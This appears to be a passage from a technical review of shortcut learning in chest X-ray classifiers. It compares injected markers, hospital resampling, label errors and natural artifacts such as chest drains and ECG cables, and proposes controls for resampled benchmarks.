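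Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the comparison into a "spurious score". They add the marker to images that a model does not assign to the marker's class, and calculate the share that the model then assigns to that class. With a threshold of 50%, the model classifies patients A and B as healthy without the marker, and only B switches when it is added, so the score in the example is 0.5.

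Adding a marker can also change a prediction by hiding or degrading signs of disease. Repeating the comparison on a model trained without markers can reveal this. Palepu and Beam's symbols passed this check, barely changing the AUC of the CNN trained on unmarked images. Boland and colleagues' squares also left such a model's AUC at about 0.75, but the noise they added lowered it from 0.754 to 0.709. Some of the noise's effect on their other models may therefore come from lost image detail.

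Researchers still need to test on unmarked images to measure how well a model learned the disease itself. In one of Boland and colleagues' experiments, the signal matched the label perfectly in training. When tested on images without the signal, the model trained with noise had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance, so it had learned nothing useful about the disease. The AUC was 0.60 for the model trained with the fixed square and 0.70 for the one trained with the moving square, compared with 0.75 after training on clean images.

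### Do explanations reveal a known marker?

Developers often inspect a model with explanation methods, many of which map the pixels that influenced a prediction. These maps are hard to check on ordinary images because nobody knows for certain what the model used, but an added marker provides a known answer to compare them with.

Sun and colleagues tested six methods on models trained to detect cardiomegaly. The test images had the same share of markers as the training images, so the models' AUCs rose as the share increased, to almost 1 when every diseased image had the marker. To score a method, they used images on which the marker changed the model's diagnosis and calculated how many of the marker's pixels were among the 10% with the highest importance in the method's map. They also measured how much the map changed when they removed the marker.

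SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP, which estimates how much each region contributes to a prediction, worked very well for tags but poorly for the bright lines. Attri-Net, a classifier that makes its predictions from visible maps, had the most balanced results. Guided Backpropagation, which traces a prediction back to the pixels, highlighted the marker about equally whether or not the training data had contained markers.

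A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), stamped the tag "CXR-ROOM1" only on CheXpert images with cardiomegaly. The tag was legible in the model's overall picture of cardiomegaly and faintly visible in its picture of edema. The two conditions often occur together, so a shortcut for one can affect the diagnosis of the other.

Adebayo and colleagues were more pessimistic. They worked with hand and knee radiographs and photographs of dogs, and added an "MGH" tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of images, such as children before puberty in the hand task. They kept a model as an example of shortcut use only if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as a normal model only if its score was below 0.1 for every signal.

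With tagged hand images, the maps from four methods resembled the correct answer fairly well, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. For blur, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. The methods also produced false positives. When a normal model received tagged images, its maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to a map that attributes the prediction to the tag.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants clearly rejected the faulty models only when they were warned about possible shortcuts and shown explanations from TCAV, a method that tests a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names in advance.

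These results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, who always examined images that contained the marker and knew where it was. Adebayo and colleagues also found that maps could reveal a visible marker under those conditions, but that the maps fail when a developer doesn't know what to look for and examines images without the marker. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to their paper, found that explanations often contain substantial information about a shortcut, but in a form that people often can't see.

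### Editing a finding into a radiograph

Generative editing adds realistic findings to a radiograph or removes them. Unlike a stamped symbol, it can be used to test how a model responds to a larger heart or a mass in the lung. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that adds findings from a text prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". The tool partly covers the radiograph with random noise, then removes the noise step by step while steering the result towards the prompt. More noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original. The tool's image generator was trained on MIMIC-CXR.

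Cooke and colleagues edited each of 100 normal MIMIC-CXR images with eight prompts. Two radiologists, one of them still in training, split the 800 results between them and judged 93% realistic. The requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of images for six prompts, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so Cooke and colleagues dropped those two. The radiologists saw no real images for comparison, which may have inflated the realism score.

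Cooke and colleagues then compared the predictions of four existing models before and after each edit. In all four, adding one finding raised the predicted probabilities of others. When the edit added a lung mass, one of the models, Ark+, scored every other finding 20 to 58 percentile points higher. They infer that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another.

The edits are a problem for this conclusion because the edited images often showed cardiomegaly when the prompt asked for something else. Cardiomegaly appeared in 92% of the images edited to show edema, which makes medical sense because heart failure often causes edema, but it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for every other prompt. So a model that predicts cardiomegaly after an edit meant to add a mass may be right. Cooke and colleagues compared the predictions with how often the radiologists saw each finding, which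 helps account for visible changes, but they acknowledge that an edit may also make changes that human readers can't see.

One such change could be to the hospital signature. A generator that learned from Boston images may add Boston texture to any image it edits, including the NIH images that Cooke and colleagues used in a second test. A useful control would be to edit each image at the same noise level with a prompt for a normal chest, and use the result as the baseline. Another option is to restrict the edit to one region. Cooke and colleagues describe an earlier tool, RadEdit, that does this, but someone has to outline the region in each image.

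Adding edited images to a training set of real NIH images raised AUC on outside data by 1% to 11% for five of six findings. But each edited image was meant to show only one new finding. This replaced one artificial correlation in the training data with another, and the model learned to underestimate other findings when one was present.

### Noise and biased sampling

Researchers can also inject a signal into a patient's records. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, did this for 30,680 intensive-care patients from several US regions, with models that predicted death in hospital. They created two scenarios:

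- For the "corrupted label", they added a column that copied the outcome but was wrong for a set share of patients. This share averaged 10%, 30% or 50% across the training regions and was 90% in the test region.
- For "correlated noise", they added random numbers to each patient's weight at admission. In training, these tended to be positive for patients who died and negative for survivors. In the test region, it was the other way round.

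Standard training had an AUC of 0.88 without any injected signal. With the extra column, the AUC fell to 0.31 when the column was wrong for 10% of training patients, 0.69 at 30% and 0.87 at 50%, where the column carried almost no information. With correlated noise, AUCs were 0.39 to 0.56 for the weaker signal and 0.21 to 0.24 for the stronger one. Seven methods designed to cope with changes between sites did little better. In the 10% case, none scored above 0.40 unless the researchers chose its settings using data from a separate region with an intermediate correlation.

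Zhang and colleagues did not run these two scenarios on X-rays because they considered both clinically meaningless there. But a symbol that is sometimes wrong works much like the corrupted label, and Boland and colleagues' pixel noise resembles the correlated noise.

On X-rays, Zhang and colleagues used biased sampling. They dropped images until pneumonia had a chosen frequency in each sex:

| Collection | Use | Men with pneumonia | Women with pneumonia |
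|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Training | 20% | 2% |
| CheXpert | Training | 10% | 3% |
| NIH | Validation | 7% | 4% |
| PadChest | Test | 5% | 5% |

Measured by odds ratio, the link between sex and pneumonia is equivalent to q = 0.78 in MIMIC-CXR and q = 0.65 in CheXpert. Standard training had an AUC of 0.64 (SD 0.03) on PadChest, compared with 0.72 (SD 0.05) without biased sampling. The correlation may not explain the whole difference, given these standard deviations and the smaller training set that resulted from dropping images.

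Giving the model each patient's sex lowered AUC from 0.77 to 0.65 in the intensive-care task, but not in the X-ray task, where AUC went from 0.64 to 0.67. The X-ray network could probably already recognise sex from the image, much as Gowda and colleagues' network gained little from being given the hospital.

### Is a crisp symbol easier to learn than a hospital?

A symbol looks the same every time, so a network can detect it by learning one small pattern. A hospital's signature is spread over the whole image and mixed with anatomy, and it varies with the machine and the patient. A network would therefore plausibly learn the symbol sooner and rely on it more, even if both predicted the label equally well.

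Predictivity and availability help to separate these effects. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines a feature's predictivity as the share of examples in which it matches the label, and its availability as how easily a model can extract and use it. In a resampled dataset with equally common labels, the predictivity of the hospital is q. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) used pictures of birds to test whether availability matters. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, while the researchers varied how often the background did. The models relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would, so predictivity alone could not explain their behaviour. Two shortcuts with the same q can therefore do different amounts of harm.

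Boland and colleagues provide the closest test on chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumothorax on 2,914 CheXpert images and varied how strongly each signal matched the label. The table shows the share of diseased patients detected when the signal pointed to the right diagnosis, minus the share detected when it pointed to the wrong one. A difference of 1 means the signal decided every case.

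| Match between signal and label in training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal in training | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The networks relied on diffuse noise about as much as on a sharp-edged square in a fixed place. Noise had a slightly larger effect, but the difference is not meaningful, because noise produced a gap of 0.13 even in a model never trained with it. The moving square was just as sharp as the fixed one but had a much weaker effect at 75% and 85%. A consistent position therefore seems to matter more than sharp edges, at least in this task.

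This noise is much simpler than a real hospital signature, but Dack and Dai's results suggest the signature is easy to learn too. The effects on diagnosis also look similar. In the atelectasis experiment, the hospital outweighed the disease in about 97% of the pairs where the two conflicted, compared with 99.9% for Palepu and Beam's symbols.

The hospital shortcut required a stronger correlation than the symbols to produce a similar result, with q = 0.95 against the equivalent of 0.87. This fits the idea that symbols are easier to learn. But the studies differ in their findings and training data, and a single symbol in the test images was stronger evidence than 0.87 suggests. A proper comparison would use the same radiographs, label and q twice, once with the hospital as the shortcut and once with a symbol as the shortcut and the hospitals balanced.

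## What else changes when the hospital changes

Taking a chest X-ray from Stanford instead of Boston changes the machine, the patient and the doctor who wrote the report, whereas stamping a symbol on the image changes only a few pixels. The formal model behind resampling allows for all of these changes, as long as images with the same hospital and label have the same distribution in training and test. Drawing images at random within each combination of hospital and label ensures this. But researchers often also assume that the hospital affects only irrelevant aspects of an image's appearance, which a good model should ignore, and no sampling procedure can make that assumption true.

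### Machines, patients and devices

Of the differences between hospitals, scanners and image processing come closest to affecting only irrelevant appearance, since the texture they leave in an image carries no information about the lungs. In a resampled dataset, they are part of the "hospital" variable. They would break the sampling assumption only if the machines changed between the training and test images. CheXpert covers 15 years, so this could happen if someone building a benchmark trained on early patients and tested on later ones, but not if they split patients at random.

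Projection, the direction in which the beam crosses the chest, matters for diagnosis. A beam from the front makes the heart look larger, so a reader has to know the projection to judge the heart's size. In *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024), a radiology resident reading chest X-rays noted on one of them that the diagnosis would depend heavily on the projection.

Resampling by hospital also changes the mix of projections. The beam enters from the front in 84% of CheXpert's frontal images and 58% of MIMIC-CXR's. If these shares are the same for both labels, then at q = 0.9 towards Boston, the beam enters from the front in 61% of diseased and 81% of healthy training images. A model could learn to treat this projection as a sign of health, although it usually means the patient was too ill to leave the bed. The two shares swap on the reversed set, so a model that used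 only the projection would lose accuracy there too. The sampling assumption still holds, but the "hospital" shortcut may partly be a projection shortcut.

A benchmark that uses a ready-made split can break the assumption, because projection may differ between the training and test images. Janizek and colleagues found that in all eight pneumonia images in CheXpert's original test split, the beam entered from the front of the body, whereas the training images included some taken from the front and some from the back.

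Hospitals also differ in their share of inpatients and in how ill their patients are. Severe pneumonia is easier to see than mild pneumonia, so if Boston's cases are more severe, a model will do better on them whether or not it uses the hospital to make its predictions. When most of the pneumonia cases come from Boston, these easier cases fall in the aligned group. The model then does better on aligned images than on conflicting ones, which looks like evidence of a shortcut. The sampling assumption still holds, because training and test draw on the same mix of mild and severe cases.

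Accompanying disease can mislead a model in a similar way. Pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, appears in 23% of Boston's images and 40% of Stanford's. If "healthy" means only "no pneumonia", and effusion is equally common with and without pneumonia at each hospital, then at q = 0.9 towards Boston about 25% of the pneumonia images and 39% of the others would show an effusion. The model would learn to treat effusion as evidence against pneumonia. Restricting the healthy group to images with no finding at all avoids this, but lets a model score well by detecting any abnormality.

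Medical devices also vary with the hospital. Rafferty and Rajan point to breathing tubes and chest drains in MIMIC-CXR and to pacemakers in CheXpert. A breathing tube is not an irrelevant visual detail, because it is evidence that a patient is very ill, even though it doesn't indicate a particular lung disease.

Balancing a dataset on devices is hard because device labels are poor. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares several sources of labels for 735 MIMIC-CXR images. The reports mention a device in 32.0% of their findings sections but only 18.0% of their impressions. Of two people who looked at the images, one marked devices in 23.9% of them and the other in 49.1%.

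### When the label itself depends on the hospital

Differences in reporting are a more serious problem because they change what the label y means. If doctors at one hospital mention every small effusion and doctors at another don't, similar images get different labels. Random sampling reproduces these reporting habits in the test set, so the sampling assumption holds for the recorded label but not for the disease.

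Rafferty and Rajan checked how reliable the labels are by asking two radiologists to review 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels. The table shows the share of labels each radiologist accepted.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
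| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

"Lung cancer" here refers to the collections' broader category of lung lesions, which may explain some of the disagreement between the radiologists and the labels. At least one radiologist rejected the label for 71 MIMIC-CXR images and 70 CheXpert images, and the original reports supported the rejection in 61 and 64 of these cases, respectively. In one example, the labeling tool recorded pneumonia even though the report reads "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

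On average, the radiologists accepted 42.5% of the pneumonia labels from Boston and 25% of those from Stanford. If these figures were exact, hospital and disease would still be linked in a dataset with q = 0.5, because Boston would supply 63% of the correctly labeled pneumonia images. But each figure comes from only 20 images, so the difference between the hospitals could easily be due to chance. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images.

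The audit may also overstate the number of errors. Suppose a share α of positive labels are wrong, the errors are unrelated to what the image shows, and all negative labels are right. Even a perfect reader would then have an AUC of 1 − α/2 against the recorded labels. The radiologists accepted 43% of CheXpert's labels for the five diseases, which gives a limit of about 0.72, or 0.75 with "no finding" included. Yet Rafferty and Rajan's best CheXpert model had an average AUC of 0.848 over the six labels. Either the radiologists rejected many correct labels, or the model had learned to predict some of the labeling errors from the image. A model that had learned one hospital's errors would probably do worse at another.

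### Losses when a model moves to another hospital

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven types of network on each of four collections and tested them on all four. They used only images taken with the beam entering from the back, so differences in projection cannot explain their results. The table gives the range of average AUCs across the seven networks.

| Training collection | Test images from the same collection | Test images from another collection |
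|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.760–0.893 | 0.498–0.582 (CheXpert) |
| CheXpert | 0.742–0.848 | 0.561–0.696 (MIMIC-CXR) |
| NIH | 0.869–0.921 | 0.484–0.538 (CheXpert) |

These losses are surprisingly large. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) also trained on NIH images and tested on CheXpert images, but AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 for one network and from 0.844 to 0.803 for another. On images from two hospitals in Hanoi, AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 and from 0.817 to 0.886.

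Chapagai and colleagues tested on external images that several radiologists had labeled by consensus, while Rafferty and Rajan used labels extracted from reports. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, had already argued that models transfer poorly because the labels, not the images, change between collections.

Wrong labels probably don't explain the whole difference. If 57% of positive labels were wrong at random, an AUC of 0.82 would fall to about 0.64, still well above the near-chance scores in the last row of the table. Rafferty and Rajan's results also vary erratically between networks. For example, two networks trained on CheXpert had AUCs of 0.880 and 0.543 on the Spanish images. A mismatch in image preparation is one possible cause, but the experiments can't confirm it.

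In both studies, decision thresholds transferred badly between hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan's models usually flagged disease in far too many patients at a new hospital. One network in Chapagai and colleagues' study made the opposite error, detecting 42.4% of edema cases at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still generally ranked Stanford patients with edema above those without it.

### The missing reference model

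To measure how much a shortcut hurts a model's performance, researchers need to know how well the model could do without it. Puli and colleagues got this reference for their bird photographs by training a network on images in which waterbirds and landbirds appeared equally often over land and water. The network reached 90% accuracy.

The researchers could not build an equivalent for X-rays because balancing the hospitals leaves other, unrecorded links in place, such as the one between department, machine and pneumonia at Mount Sinai. The label errors are another obstacle. A model trained with q = 0.5 could still use the unrecorded links, but it is a useful comparison because it shows what the researchers' own link adds to any shortcuts that already exist within each hospital.

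### Does the image border contain signs of pneumonia?

Puli and colleagues' method of weighting images by their border assumes that the border contains no physiological signs of pneumonia. If it did contain them, the method would discard some of the evidence the model needs.

Sourget and colleagues tested a similar idea on PadChest, whose images all come from one hospital. They covered the lungs with a black rectangle and trained a network on what was left. The network still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and projection reached 0.60, so those three facts explain only part of the result. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) reports that its best average AUC, 0.794, came from full images rather than images masked to show only the lungs.

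The area outside the lungs therefore contains information about pneumonia that doesn't come from differences between hospitals. Little of this information seems to come from visible disease. The resident found only 2 of the 35 conditions present in images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart that the mask had left uncovered. The network may have used devices, the patient's build or traces of the scanner.

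When Sourget and colleagues tested the network on NIH images, its AUC for pneumonia fell to 0.52. The drop is consistent with the network having learned cues specific to one hospital, but the test was unfair because the network had been trained only on images without lungs, and the NIH images were complete. A network trained on full images reached only 0.62.

Puli and colleagues' border also differs from the area outside the lungs. It covers 44% of the image, but only 35% to 40% of the average image in the two collections lies outside the anatomy that Dack and Dai mapped. The border must therefore contain some of that anatomy, though it could be collarbone or diaphragm rather than lung.

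The premise is roughly right about visible signs of pneumonia, but the border contains information about how ill the patient is. Weighting by the border may remove some of this information along with the hospital's influence. Cropping out the border doesn't solve the problem either. When Puli and colleagues did this, standard training reached only 39% accuracy on the reversed test set, compared with 37% for the full image, because the middle of the image also reveals the hospital.

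### What balancing does to real pooled data

Compton and colleagues' experiments show the effect of these differences when the correlation between hospital and diagnosis isn't controlled. When adding a second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy, the drop was usually largest if the disease was rarer there than at the original hospital.

Discarding images to balance the pooled data nearly always reduced the harm from pooling, though not always by enough to beat training on a single hospital. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 settings where pooling had done no harm.

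Loss of data is a likely reason that balancing sometimes lowers worst-group accuracy. Making pneumonia as common at Stanford as in Boston means discarding about 124,000 of Stanford's 192,000 images. When Compton and colleagues repeated the balancing experiment with the size of the training set fixed, worst-group accuracy fell in 16% of settings, down from 27%.

Balancing also leaves every other difference between the hospitals in place. A network trained on both must fit two kinds of image and two sets of reporting habits, which may hurt its performance more than the extra images help.

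### Why balancing can fail even with enough data

Balancing makes the hospital independent of the label across the whole dataset, but the two can still be linked among images that look the same. This happens when disease and hospital both affect the same feature.

Suppose that pneumonia makes the lungs one unit brighter on the image, that Boston's processing does the same, and that brightness is the model's only input.

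| Group | Brightness | Share of images at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, healthy | 0 | 25% |
| Stanford, diseased | 1 | 25% |
| Boston, healthy | 1 | 25% |
| Boston, diseased | 2 | 25% |

Knowing the hospital alone doesn't help with diagnosis, because half the patients at each hospital are diseased. But among images with a brightness of 1, every Stanford patient is diseased and every Boston patient is healthy. A model trained on this balanced set can do no better than chance on those images, so it gets half of the conflicting images right and all of the aligned ones. Its accuracy is 95% on a test set with q = 0.9 towards Boston, 75% on the balanced set and 55% on the reversed set. Its accuracy therefore depends on the correlation in the test set, even though the training set had none.

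The problem disappears if the image also clearly shows which hospital it came from. The model can then subtract Boston's extra brightness and diagnose every patient correctly, while a model that ignored the hospital would do worse. Using the hospital here is a way to read the image properly rather than a shortcut, much as a radiologist takes the projection into account when judging the size of a heart.

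Puli and colleagues prove a stronger result with normally distributed variables. The label y has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the hospital variable z equals a·y plus noise, so a sets the strength of the link. The image has two features, y − z and y + z, each with added noise. A model trained at a = 0, where label and hospital are independent, gives both features some weight. At other values of a, it does worse than a model that ignores the image whenever

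(a² − 4a) / 20 > ½ ln(5/2)

This is true when a is below about −1.6 or above about 5.6. The paper gives limits of −1 and 5, which don't satisfy its own formula. The sum of the two features is safe to use because z cancels out, leaving 2y plus noise. The penalty in the paper's training method is meant to find such combinations.

The evidence that this matters for real X-rays is thin. Compton and colleagues report that balancing failed most often for atelectasis, and that the hospital was slightly harder to predict from the features of their atelectasis models than from those of other models (93% against 99%). But Gowda and colleagues' rebalanced atelectasis models scored almost the same on the balanced and reversed test sets, and a strongly mixed feature should have produced a clear difference. Loss of data is a simpler explanation for most of the cases where balancing failed in Compton and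 colleagues' study.

### Controls for a resampled benchmark

A low score on the reversed set could come from a shortcut, harder images at one hospital, or poor labels. Five controls help distinguish these explanations.

1. Train a second model with q = 0.5, on the same number of images and with the same share of diseased ones. Comparing the two models on the balanced test set separates reliance on the hospital from the difficulty of the disease and from label errors common to both training sets. It doesn't rule out shortcuts within each hospital.

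2. Train a model on each hospital alone, again with the same number of images. It cannot learn that disease is more common at one hospital than at the other. If it ranks Boston's patients as sicker than Stanford's anyway, the cause must lie in the images themselves, for example in more severe disease. If it beats the model trained with q = 0.5, then combining the hospitals has a cost even without a correlation.

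3. Match the four cells on projection and age, so that each contains the same share of bedside images and of patients in each age band. A remaining gap between aligned and conflicting images can't then come from either of these. Matching is expensive. When Rafferty and Rajan kept only images with the beam entering from the back, they had 3,228 pneumonia images from Boston and 1,198 from Stanford. It also leaves differences in severity that nobody recorded.

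4. Swap the hospital that supplies most of the disease and repeat the whole experiment. Let S be the part of the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy that comes from the shortcut, and D the part that arises because some images are easier. Easy images that are aligned in one version are conflicting in the other, so the gap is S + D in the first version and S − D in the second. If the gaps were 40 and 20 points, the shortcut would account for 30 points and the difference in difficulty for 10. The calculation assumes that the shortcut is equally strong in both directions. The model trained with q = 0.5 offers a check, because its own gap should be close to D.

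5. Test every model at a third hospital, preferably on images that several radiologists have labeled. If a correction method improves results there, it has done more than adapt the model to the two training hospitals, and the consensus labels make it unlikely that the gain comes from imitating errors in the training labels. The builder should compare each score with that of the q = 0.5 model and report errors at a fixed threshold as well as AUC.

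## What control gains and loses against natural artifacts

Natural artifacts are non-disease features already present in clinical images, such as chest drains, ECG leads and side markers. The errors they cause in a benchmark could also affect real patients. But researchers usually don't know which images contain a given artifact, and they can't change how often it accompanies the disease.

### Chest drains

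The best-known natural artifact is the chest drain in images of pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) reported its effect in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist reviewed NIH images that a DenseNet-121 had misclassified and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain.

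| Pneumothorax images | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not reported |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The model did worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal. They need the diagnosis more than patients with a drain, who are already receiving treatment.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set had a drain, but that figure is probably too high. If they compared the pneumothorax images with and without drains against the same negative images, the overall AUC is the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by group size. An overall AUC of 0.87 then implies that 59% had a drain. Pedersen and colleagues count 1,692 drains among 2,665 pneumothorax images in the NIH test set, or 63%.

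These AUCs don't prove that the model used the drain, because pneumothoraces with a drain could also be larger or easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. Its networks, trained on NIH and CheXpert images, predicted higher probabilities of pneumothorax for patients with a drain, even among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, for whom pneumothorax size can't explain the difference.

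The same study also linked chest drains to a known difference in how well models detect pneumothorax in men and women. In its labeled CheXpert sample, about half of the pneumothorax patients of either sex had a drain, compared with 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women without pneumothorax. By odds ratio, the natural link between drain and pneumothorax is equivalent to q = 0.65 for men and 0.71 for women. AUC differed significantly between the sexes on a test set with the natural frequency of drains, but not on one where drains were equally common in both sexes. Drains therefore probably explain much of the difference, although a non-significant result doesn't show that it disappeared.

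Labeling drains is the main obstacle to this kind of research. For the NIH images, human labels exist only for patients with a pneumothorax, so *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) used a network to label the rest. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five of the images and found drains in three that the network had labeled "no drain". The network also labeled 46% of test images without pneumothorax as having a drain, which seems high compared with the 15% to 23% at Stanford, so it may also be marking drains where there are none.

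Pedersen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. They split the negative images by drain as well, so each AUC compares only images with the same drain status, and the drain could not help the model rank them. These AUCs are therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses drains, and the gap between them is not comparable to the much larger effect in the table.

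### ECG leads and pacemakers

Olesen and colleagues found a second artifact with a method that doesn't require researchers to know what they are looking for. They grouped test images by the features a model computed for them, picked the groups with the largest and smallest errors, and looked at the images. In the atelectasis task, the groups seemed to differ in ECG cables, so they labeled 100 images from each:

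| Patients | Images with cables in the worst group | Images with cables in the best group |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

A model that treated cables as a sign of atelectasis would produce this pattern. But patients on a heart monitor are often sicker in other visible ways, and nobody erased the cables to see whether the predictions changed, so the pattern gives good reason to suspect the effect but doesn't measure it.

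The evidence is weaker still for pacemakers. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, studied 1,296 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. A network could recognise pacemakers with an AUC of 0.97, yet a perfect correlation between pacemakers and heart failure in the training data did no measurable harm. Only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

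### COVID-19 datasets with a different source for each diagnosis

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, few hospitals had published X-rays of both infected and uninfected patients. Many researchers took positive images from one source and negative images from another, which is the same as setting q = 1. Some used children aged one to five as the negative group, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average.

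Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, measured the effect by swapping the sources. They used positive and negative images from 11 medical centres in the Valencia region of Spain, and from COVIDx, a popular dataset whose negative images all came from one collection and whose positive images came from five others. They trained four types of network on Valencian positives and COVIDx negatives, tested them on COVIDx positives and Valencian negatives, and then did the reverse.

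The COVIDx images don't give a clean reversal, because its positive and negative images come from different places. The Valencian images do, since they have one label in training and the other in the test. Dhont and colleagues report precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of COVID-19 cases detected). With 300 images per label in each test set, these give the error rate on Valencian images:

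| Valencian images in training | Errors on Valencian test images with the same label | Errors on Valencian test images with the other label |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | 0–2% | about 95–100% |
| All negative | 0–2% | 92–96% |

The networks had learned to recognise images from Valencia, but almost nothing about COVID-19 that could outweigh that cue. Networks trained on Valencian images with and without COVID-19 detected only 59% to 71% of cases, but did about as well on COVIDx (57% to 72%).

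When Dhont and colleagues blacked out everything except the lungs, networks trained on COVIDx still scored about as high on COVIDx and as low on the Valencian images, so text in the corners was not the main cause of the gap. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested for specific cues with networks that each respond to only one kind of difference. Sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative images in COVIDx, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled.

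Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, tried to reduce the problem by choosing more similar sources. They trained their first model on German COVID-19 images and American pneumonia images. Its AUC was 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. They trained their second model on COVID-19 and pneumonia images from the same regional health system in Valencia, and the corresponding AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63. Similar sources helped, but the pneumonia images were taken before the pandemic, so a model could still use differences between years to predict the diagnosis.

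### Three designs compared

The table compares these natural cases with the two controlled designs.

| | Natural artifacts | Resampled hospitals | Injected markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the shortcut known for every image? | Seldom, because someone has to label it | Yes | Yes |
| Can researchers vary its strength? | Not without labeling and resampling | Yes, within the supply of images | Yes, freely |
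| Are there many conflicting cases? | Often few, and none if each diagnosis has its own source | As many as the rarest cell allows | As many as the researcher chooses |
| Can they isolate its effect? | Rarely | They can isolate the effect of the correlation, but not of a single feature | Yes, by scoring an image with and without the marker |
| Is it tied to treatment or severity? | Often | Partly, through the mix of patients | No |
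| Does it resemble what models meet in clinics? | Yes | Partly, because the hospitals are real but the rates are not | Only if it imitates a real tag or device |

Control makes causal claims possible. If two training sets have the same size and the same share of diseased images, and differ only in q, a difference in accuracy beyond chance must come from the correlation. In contrast, the gap between an AUC of 0.94 on images with chest drains and 0.77 on those without could reflect the model's use of the drain, the size of the pneumothorax or the quality of the labels, and no further analysis of the same test set could fully separate these. A controlled design also lets others repeat the experiment at a weaker or stronger correlation.

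But a controlled experiment shows only what a model does under conditions a researcher chose. It can't show that those conditions are common or that the resulting errors affect an important group of patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' result shows both, because it identifies such a group that the model often misses under ordinary conditions. Natural cases also reveal shortcuts that nobody would have thought to inject.

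Another argument for natural artifacts is that some of them still correlate with the diagnosis at other hospitals. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that relies on drains may do well at a third hospital too, and an external test would not expose the problem. A model that relies on the texture of Boston's images doesn't have this advantage at other hospitals. Results about hospital shortcuts therefore don't apply to treatment shortcuts, even at the same q.

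Researchers need both kinds of evidence because controlled designs are better for finding out why a model fails and whether a correction works, while natural artifacts are better for deciding which failures are worth investigating and correcting.

### Setting the strength of a real attribute

Some researchers combine the two approaches by resampling images according to a real feature of the patient.

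#### Drains at a chosen strength

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built training sets in which 75% of pneumothorax patients and 25% of the others had a drain. With standard training on CheXpert, a DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.995 on images with both pneumothorax and a drain or neither, and 0.226 on images with only one of the two.

They argue that the model was not behaving irrationally, because it had correctly learned that pneumothorax was more common among patients with drains. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the scores of sick and healthy patients with the same drain status follow normal curves of equal width, d standard deviations apart. At q = 0.75 the odds ratio is 9, so a model that uses the drain exactly as much as the training data justify has an AUC of

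Φ((d² + ln 9) / (d√2)) on aligned images and Φ((d² − ln 9) / (d√2)) on conflicting ones,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the model ranks 73% of pairs correctly when both patients have the same drain status, d is 0.87 and the two AUCs are 0.99 and 0.12. The measured 0.226 is higher than 0.12, so the model did not rely on drains more than the training data warranted. Even a moderate correlation can push the AUC on conflicting images far below chance when the disease is hard to see.

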